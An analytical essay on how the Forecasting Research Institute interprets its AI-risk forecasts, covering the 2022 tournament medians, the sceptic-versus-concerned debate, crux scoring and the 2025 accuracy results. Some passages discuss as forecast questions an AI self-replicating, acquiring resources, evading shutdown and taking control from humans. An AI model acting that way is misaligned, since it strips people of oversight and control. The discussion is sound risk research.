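# How the Forecasting Research Institute interprets its AI risk forecasts

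## The 2022 tournament and FRI's first reading of its results

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how people predict the future and how to improve their predictions. Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, co-founded it. Between June and October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions) and 80 experts gave probabilities for threats to humanity such as nuclear war, disease and artificial intelligence. By the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

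FRI has returned to that gap several times since. Its first interpretation, in 2023, was cautious, and much of the caution came from a difficulty the tournament's designers faced before they asked any questions.

### A forecast that nobody can score

Superforecasters earn the title by forecasting accurately. The original ones earned it through their rank at the end of a forecasting season, which ran for about nine months and had more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). Over that many questions, luck mostly averages out. The prediction polls measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

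Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be tested this way. The answer is decades away, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score them. If humanity survives, we would still learn little from this one question about who had the better judgment. A forecaster who said 0.38% would score 0.000014 and one who said 3% would score 0.0009, but survival is only about 1.03 times as probable on the lower forecast as on the higher one.

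A few months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, became FRI's research director, and the XPT tested several of the remedies he and Tetlock had been working on.

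### Stages, payments and a substitute for outcomes

Tetlock's team told applicants on the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they would compete on the accuracy of their forecasts and the persuasiveness of their reasons. According to the call for participants, forecasters would spend at least three hours a week on the tournament for 12 to 16 weeks and receive between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy endorsed the project in the call. He said Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but he expected to fund later work on forecasting existential risk.

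The tournament had 59 questions, many with several dates attached. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study that used the XPT's forecasts on biological risk, describes the early stages. Participants first submitted forecasts alone. FRI then put them into online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, it merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members argued again and submitted individual forecasts again. A fourth and final stage followed. Forecasts remained individual throughout, but each team wrote a joint rationale summarising its members' arguments, and FRI gave prizes for good ones.

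Paying forecasters for accuracy was harder for dates after 2030, when waiting for the outcome is less feasible. For these questions FRI used a method called reciprocal scoring, which Rose Hadshar explains in a post on the AI results written jointly with FRI. Each forecaster gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. FRI graded the predictions about other people. Someone who privately believed 5%, but guessed that the superforecasters' median would be 0.4% and the experts' 3%, would have scored very well. FRI calls skill at predicting other people's forecasts intersubjective accuracy.

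Reciprocal scores could matter because people who predict their fellow forecasters' answers well may also predict events well. Some evidence supports this for short-range forecasts, where reciprocal scores correlate with ordinary accuracy. Hadshar and FRI said it is unknown whether this holds over decades.

### The medians

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
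| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

"Catastrophe" here means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. "Extinction" means that the human population falls below 5,000, so it doesn't require the death of literally everyone. The numbers in brackets count the people who answered. (Anyone who goes back to the posts will find the overall group sizes reversed in Hadshar's, which has 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams, in another post co-written with FRI, has them the right way round, and 88 superforecasters could hardly have answered the AI questions if there had been only 80.)

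The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of catastrophe, counting all causes. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. Both extinction figures are about two to three times as high as the same groups' forecasts for extinction from AI alone.

The superforecasters' medians for individual extinction risks also don't add up to their total. The medians for AI, nuclear war, disease and natural causes sum to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% total. FRI asked about the total as a separate question, and the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another. AI accounts for about four-fifths of the 0.47%, so even this sceptical group considered it the most likely of the four causes of extinction. They considered nuclear war more likely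 than AI to cause a catastrophe, giving it a 4% chance by 2100.

A median also doesn't show how widely a group's answers vary. Saying that superforecasters think the risk is 0.38% means only that half of the 88 said 0.38% or less and half said 0.38% or more. Twenty-nine experts would have a median of 3% if fourteen said 2%, one said 3% and fourteen said 4%, but also if the first fourteen said zero and the last fourteen said 60%. One participant later mentioned having put AI extinction at 22%. The rather narrow confidence intervals in FRI's report don't show this variation either. As a commenter under FRI's announcement pointed out, they concern the median person's answer and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty.

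Dividing each group's median forecast for AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought it that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The result is 18% for superforecasters (0.38 divided by 2.13) and 25% for the AI experts. These are ratios of medians, so we shouldn't rely on them much, but they are surprisingly close. Most of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity in the first place.

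The teams' rationales fit this only partly. Sceptics stressed that to get the population below 5,000, an AI would have to hunt down island villages and uncontacted tribes, with great effort and little gain. This logistical argument is about extinction and has little bearing on catastrophe. Other arguments apply to catastrophe as well, since some forecasters doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, or thought that people would refuse to hand it critical systems. More worried forecasters replied that progress had been faster than predicted, that people would be tempted to hand over control anyway for the sake of efficiency, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once.

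Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain some of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, of whom a little over twenty answered. This narrowed the difference between the groups from ninefold to sixfold.

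### No winner

In 2023, Hadshar and FRI considered what the XPT forecasts reveal about AI risk and concluded, "This is unclear." They sided with neither the superforecasters nor the experts. Superforecasters had shown their skill mostly on short-term questions about geopolitics and economics, and there was little evidence that it carries over to technical fields, distant dates or unprecedented events. There was also little evidence that experts do better. Hadshar and FRI wrote that a reader's conclusion would depend a great deal on what that reader already believed about AI timelines and about whom to trust.

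The full report's abstract ended with questions: why the experts' much higher estimates didn't sway the superforecasters, and vice versa, and why people with money at stake didn't converge after months of debate and millions of words. FRI's announcement presented this as one of the main results, reporting that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

One piece of evidence favored the lower forecasts. In both groups, forecasters with better intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of risk from every source. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave a median forecast of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median for the top fifth of AI experts was 0.24%, which is below the median for all superforecasters. Hadshar and FRI thought it plausible that the measure tracks real accuracy, in which case the lower forecasts would deserve more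 weight.

But that top fifth of AI experts is five people. The superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar and FRI allowed that familiarity might explain this edge, since superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The best scorers' own views were well below the middle of either group, so their success can't be fully explained by people's tendency to assume others think as they do, which favours those with views near the middle.

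People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Specialist knowledge of AI doesn't obviously explain why someone would worry more about pathogens. A general outlook on how fragile the world is would explain it, and so might a habit of giving larger or smaller numbers to unlikely events. But the gap between the groups in percentage points was largest on AI and smallest on nuclear war, so a general outlook doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

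FRI also compared the forecasters most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators and found them surprisingly close on most. If both groups expect much the same from the next few years, events in those years will prove both right or both wrong, and so won't settle the argument between them. FRI planned to check accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050 to see whether forecasters who are accurate over one time range are also accurate over the next. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the first of these accuracy scores.

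### Who took part, and why the debate faded

Of the 80 experts, 32 were AI experts, 15 studied long-run risks in general, 12 worked on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. FRI had recruited them by writing to organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising through blogs and Twitter. Two analysts then sorted the applicants by publications and work history. The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students and think-tank generalists.

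About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. FRI may therefore have recruited people who were already alarmed, and a wider sample of AI researchers might have given a lower median. FRI cautioned that the experts who signed up should not be taken as representative of their fields. But 44% of the experts had also spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. People who study a danger tend to be those who take it seriously, so it's hard to see how a tournament could recruit knowledgeable people without also recruiting alarmed ones.

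A reader who went through the report commented under FRI's announcement that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. The reader also guessed, without data, that experts who join such an odd project are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including ideas about doom. The table includes forecasts from 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts, so the medians may well include people who gave a forecast and then left before debate with the other side had much chance to change it.

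Participants who wrote about the tournament mostly remembered fatigue. One said that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been participating for months, and FRI had stopped requiring forum activity after the first team stage. He thought other causes of the deadlock were stronger, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another, commenting under FRI's announcement, doubted that a slow comment thread was suited to such complicated arguments and had wanted to set up calls. A third, whose dozen teammates mostly used anonymous usernames, spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten the details by the time it arrived.

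Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought the discussion had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. FRI had asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and to look at more if they could. McCluskey would have preferred to drop most of them and debate a few important ones, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability. He found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same hype that had disappointed people before, and he couldn't get them to look closely. His main success was with someone who was greatly puzzled by how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he came to think the problem might be solvable.

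Others were harsher. Some recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one claimed that FRI had counted him as a superforecaster when he wasn't one. But another participant found that most of the best discussion came late. These are the memories of a handful of people who chose to comment, so I wouldn't rely much on any single one. Together, though, they weaken the inference that if months of argument moved nobody, no argument could. In many teams there may not have been much argument, a possibility that FRI tested in a follow-up study.

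Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. FRI did not update the forecasts afterwards, so the 0.38% and the 3% reflect participants' views shortly before most of the public had tried a chatbot like it. Some participants have since said that their estimates have risen.

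## The follow-up debate between sceptics and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023, FRI repeated the debate about AI under better conditions. It picked 22 people who disagreed sharply, paid them by the hour and asked them to work out together why they disagreed, a format psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024 that the two months had hardly changed either side's views.

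Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and their reasoning had impressed FRI or their fellow forecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and FRI expected them to put the probability above 10%. FRI recruited them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism community.

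Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Little of that small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were reacting to AI that spring, just after GPT-4 came out. Among the sceptics, one corrected a typo, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

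FRI considered four explanations for why the disagreement persisted. It largely rejected two of them, that the two sides hadn't properly engaged with each other and that they expected different things by 2030. It found support for the other two, that they expected different things in the longer run and that they disagreed about matters that go well beyond AI.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

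After the XPT, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. The new study largely addressed this complaint. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and FRI moderated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also had a reading list on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

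At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers matched fairly well. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it very hard to kill everybody, distrusted long theoretical arguments and believed extinction would require many separate things to go wrong. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought both that alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) was an unsolved technical problem and that competition would make developers careless.

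A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary post pointed out that the concerned group's list began with the claim that survival needs many things to go right, and that the sceptics' version of the concerned case had nothing like it. This is an important omission. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described the whole dispute as one in which sceptics get a low probability of extinction by multiplying together the steps it requires, while the concerned get a low probability of survival by doing the same with the steps survival requires. People can list an opponent's points accurately and still not see how they fit together. FRI accepted that there might be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach.

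FRI called the evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the study tested only one side well. It was a good test of whether sceptics would become more concerned after proper exposure to the case for worry, but a weaker test of whether concerned forecasters would become more sceptical, since they spent well under half as many hours as the sceptics and had no equivalent course of reading.

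It is not very unusual for adversarial collaborations to leave participants' beliefs unchanged. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in one, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### How to score a crux

FRI calls a question a crux if it resolves soon and its answer would change someone's long-range forecast. If the groups disagreed because they expected different things from the next few years, the answer to some crux should bring their forecasts closer together. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that forecasters answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on.

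Each forecaster gave the probability of the crux event, C, and the probability of existential catastrophe, U, if C happened. FRI then worked out what the forecaster must believe about U if C didn't happen. From these numbers it calculated the crux's value of information (VOI), which measures how much one person should expect to learn from the answer:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

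D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The measure gives the loss a forecaster should expect under a logarithmic scoring rule from forecasting q when the right probability is p. FRI preferred logarithms to plain differences because it thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

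FRI illustrates VOI with a hypothetical forecaster, Alice, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and of a certain crux at 35%. If the crux happens, she would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and if not, she would lower it to 15.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, the crux has a VOI of 0.0045 for her. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a VOI of 0.217, so the crux provides about 2% of the maximum. Although that share is small, the crux would rank with the best FRI found for the concerned group.

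The second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), is about two people. It takes their present disagreement and subtracts the disagreement they should expect after the crux resolves:

VOD = G(now) − (p × G(if C) + (1 − p) × G(if not C))

Here G is the gap between the two people's forecasts a and b, which FRI measures as D(a, b) + D(b, a). The two people usually disagree about how likely C is, so FRI takes the geometric mean of their odds and converts it to a probability, p. A positive VOD means that their forecasts should end up closer together, and a negative one that they should end up further apart.

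A single question could in principle account for nearly all of the disagreement between two forecasters. Suppose Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, and FRI calculates that learning the answer would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

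### The best crux, and how little it would settle

Nothing in the study came close to that. The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI models could be dangerous. The median sceptic gave such a conclusion a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant 25%.

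If the crux happened, the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. This seems to show that sceptics are open to persuasion by the right evidence, but a forecaster with exactly these views would expect an average move of about 0.018 percentage points, ignoring direction. The forecaster gives the crux a 1% chance, so the futures in which it happens contribute 1% × 1%, or 0.01 points, to the overall risk of 0.1%. The other 0.09 points must come from the remaining 99% of futures, which makes the risk in them about 0.091%. The forecaster therefore expects a 1% chance of going up by 0.9 points and a 99% chance of going down by about 0.009. Weighted by their probabilities, these moves cancel exactly, as they must for anyone whose forecasts are consistent.

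One sceptic discovered this rule by accident during the project. On a call, the sceptic estimated that there was maybe a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that the forecast was already too low and decided to multiply it by ten. FRI makes a related point about the whole group. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of it ever going above 1% without contradicting themselves.

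The tenfold figure also compares two medians, which may come from different people. The sceptic with the median VOI on this question, alias Flint, would raise their forecast only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

FRI's headline result is that a top crux would close about 5% of the gap. To get this figure, FRI ranked all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant by the share of their disagreement the question would remove, then took the middle pair, Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (a concerned participant).

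| | Blake | Yael | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the crux event | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, present forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if the event happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake's view hardly changes whether or not METR finds the dangerous abilities. If METR does find them, Yael becomes more worried and the two end up further apart. They get closer only if the years pass without such a finding and Yael becomes a little less worried. FRI warned that the crux wouldn't bring the groups to a middle position.

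The narrowing also depends on whose probabilities we use. FRI's compromise between 15% and 31.5% is about 22%. If we weight the two outcomes by Yael's own 31.5% instead, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, and with Blake's 15% it falls to about 20.9. So the 5% is roughly what the pair should expect if the truth about METR's findings lies somewhere between them. (FRI says the gap would shrink by 1.22 points, to 21.48. It seems to have applied the 5.35% reduction in its logarithmic measure directly to the 22.7 points. Averaging the gaps in the table gives about 21.7, a fall of about one point, which is also the figure in FRI's abstract.)

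The same question would reduce disagreement more for some other pairs. It would remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint and a concerned participant called Riley, though a few pairs would end up further apart. It is also somewhat unclear what the question means, so someone who says 1% and someone who says 25% may be imagining different events. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong wondered whether a model "evades deactivation" if it keeps spare copies running, or whether it has to break into secured computing clusters, which would be much harder.

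This doesn't completely rule out the second explanation, because the two groups did expect different things by 2030. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, and the median sceptic gave 10%. But the median person in each group wouldn't have changed their risk forecast at all on learning whether this had happened, or on learning whether US growth had averaged 4% a year, a common subject in public arguments about AI.

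However, FRI tested only one question at a time and never asked what people would think if several surprising things happened together. Ten separate 5% cruxes might together explain much of the disagreement or very little, depending on how much they overlap. Some answers were also unstable. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe if AI caused two large and escalating disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's. FRI found no single near-term question that explains the disagreement, but it's harder to conclude that near-term expectations as a whole don't explain it.

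### Harm within a thousand years

The study's most quoted result came from a participant's suggestion to ask about a wider range of outcomes over a much longer period. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. It then asked about a cluster of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

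| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' first three figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, led with the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. This finding corrects the impression that people who put the risk at 0.1% think AI is harmless. Several of the sceptics objected to being called sceptics, and one said they considered a 1% risk high.

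The groups' initial forecasts for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 250-fold apart, but their forecasts for the wider cluster by the same date are less than fivefold apart. Most of the convergence therefore comes from counting less extreme harms rather than from lengthening the period. The groups also have different harms in mind. The sceptics gave a higher median than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, for people misusing AI in a way that causes a large fall in well-being by 2100. For a powerful AI intentionally causing extinction by then, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%. Both groups could therefore see a one in three chance of something terrible and still disagree widely about what is likely to happen.

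FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". The sceptics expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100, but expected humans to stay in charge for another 350 years.

The sceptics told FRI that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They added that society might decide not to use the AI it had built. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Many sceptics also expected AI to remain a tool, or to stay under adequate control. The concerned group thought that the step from powerful AI to something far beyond human ability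 could be short, and that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to gather resources and resist interference.

This makes FRI's third explanation convincing, but incomplete. The groups do have very different expectations for the period after 2030, above all about how long humans will keep control. The explanation does not explain why they still differed after spending two months reading the same arguments.

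### Two ideas of what is extraordinary

FRI's last explanation for the disagreement is a deeper difference in worldview. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within a few decades, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves, given how bad the arrival of humans had been for large mammals on most continents. The sceptics also relied on the usual slow pace of change and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, to which the concerned group gave more weight.

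The best numerical support comes from two cruxes about other people's opinions. The most informative near-term question for the sceptics was whether the median XPT superforecaster would, in 2030, put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The second question had no value to the median sceptic, and it would widen the gap between the groups more than any other question in the study, by about 10% for the median pair. Each side expected its own people to change their minds for good reasons, but didn't expect this of the other side's experts.

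Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doubted that "worldview" is the right word. One objected that we can't call trust in long theoretical arguments a worldview until we know that the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects too, and that it may be special pleading if they do so only for AI. Another thought the group might rely on such arguments because of the position they were defending, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why the past is a poor guide, while their opponent can just point to the record. The first reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them, and that failing to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a bad sign.

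FRI had no data on how its participants reason about other subjects, and listed this as a topic for future research. It also mentioned personality and motivated reasoning as possibilities, and its later work on the XPT returned to one form of motivated reasoning, the search for confirming evidence. So the evidence for the fourth explanation is mainly quotations from the debate and the failure of simpler explanations. It's plausible, but FRI has much less evidence for it than for the third.

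### A polarised sample and a narrow definition

FRI chose people for their disagreement, looking for sceptics below 1% and concerned participants above 10%, so the medians of 0.12% and 20% don't estimate what any wider population believes. The concerned group's 20% is far above the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction, and this study's slightly broader outcome probably explains only a little of the gap. The selection also left few participants with intermediate views, who might have shown how people come to hold them. Even so, by the end the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4%.

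Because each side had only eleven people, chance also affects the ranking of the cruxes. FRI checked this by drawing new groups of eleven at random from its participants, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the ranking. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top. Among the sceptics, the order below the first few questions was mostly due to chance.

Another problem is that the definition of existential catastrophe leaves out many of the AI outcomes that worry people. If AI systems permanently seized control of the world but left a hundred million people alive with a working economy, it wouldn't count. This affected at least one forecast. A concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might well take over without wiping everyone out. That made the group appear more optimistic, although this person had only changed their mind about which disaster to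 expect.

FRI's reply draws on another question, about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. The median sceptic put this at 1% and the median concerned participant at 32%. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the disagreement goes deeper than whether a few survivors would be left after an AI disaster. That answers the objection about survivors, but a takeover that kills hardly anyone falls outside this question too. The nearest evidence is the 405 years between the groups' dates for AI displacing humans, which suggests that a definition covering bloodless takeovers would leave them at least as divided about this century. (Not everyone thought displacement would be a bad thing, so the two questions aren't the same.)

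The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 title referred to the "roots" of the disagreement and the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the new one refers to belief updating and the "limits" of the method. The new title better describes what FRI measured, because the forecasts before and after the debate show clearly how little people changed their estimates, but the reasons remain partly a matter of interpretation.

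## The first scored forecasts and the newer expert panel

FRI's 2023 report left open why months of debate had changed almost nobody's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version of the XPT study published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The deadlock is less puzzling if participants had limited time and attention and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, rather than weighing each piece of evidence impartially and revising their probabilities to match. This is easier to get away with when a question resolves in 2100, because nobody will be embarrassed by a poor score.

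Karger and colleagues supported this with two results. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates, but not for near ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. In 2023 FRI had reported related patterns, such as the near agreement on short-run indicators, but had not used them to support a psychological explanation.

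Both results have more innocent explanations. An unbiased person who expects AI to become dangerous around 2050 should give an ordinary forecast for 2024 and an alarming one for 2100. Overestimating other people's forecasts is better evidence of a bias, since the XPT rewarded people for predicting each other correctly. But people commonly assume that others think as they do, which would produce the same mistake without any search for confirmation. The results also concern only the worried forecasters, although a distant resolution date protects forecasts of 0.1% and 30% equally from being tested. The bias explanation may well account for the deadlock, but it gives us no reason to favour either side. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

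### What had happened by 2025

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published accuracy scores for the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had known outcomes. (The 172 presumably counts each date attached to a question separately.) The 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Both groups had expected much less progress in AI than occurred.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
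|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages.

The experts had given each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. The four outcomes are far from independent, because the same advances in language models lie behind all of them. Together they probably favour the experts' picture of AI progress by much closer to the roughly 3 to 1 that a single question provides than to the 65 to 1 or so we would get by multiplying the four ratios. That is still much stronger evidence than humanity's survival to 2100 would provide.

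Other evidence suggests this wasn't a fluke. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH and similar tests. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares various forecasts, including Todd's own, with the progress of the previous 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic.

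Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

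In all six comparisons, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts. This hurt their accuracy on AI and helped it on climate, which is probably partly why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the XPT was only 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple algorithms do well on both.

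Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts, which is a reason to prefer the XPT's medians to any one participant's opinion. The medians may have slightly outperformed the no-change algorithm, but not the trend. A median helps most when people err in different directions, because their mistakes cancel. On AI benchmarks, nearly everyone erred in the same direction, so the medians did too.

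### Whether accuracy in 2025 tells us whom to trust about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge long-range forecasts. It compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. It concluded that short-range accuracy gives "limited evidence about whose longer-term risk assessments are most credible so far."

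The scored forecasts somewhat weaken the sceptics' case. In 2023 the best evidence for it was that people who were good at predicting other forecasters' answers tended to give lower forecasts of risk. Once FRI could score forecasts against actual outcomes, the more accurate forecasters were no less worried than the others. Skill at predicting other people's answers might still indicate accuracy over longer periods, but nobody has shown that it does.

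The scores also mix very different subjects. FRI's summary describes the four AI outcomes in the table, about a tenth of the 38, and mentions other indicators of AI progress without listing them. It doesn't report accuracy on AI separately. How well someone forecasts the price of hydrogen probably has little to do with their judgment of AI risk, and mixing the subjects could hide a real pattern. If people who expect little change did worse on AI and better on other subjects, their total scores would look average, and the correlation between scores and forecasts of AI risk would be near zero even if the worried forecasters had been clearly better on AI.

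A separate AI score would have its own problem. Suppose a hundred participants expected fast progress and also feared AI. If progress then turned out to be fast, all hundred would score well. Because they all made much the same forecast, their high scores would count as roughly one confirmation, not a hundred.

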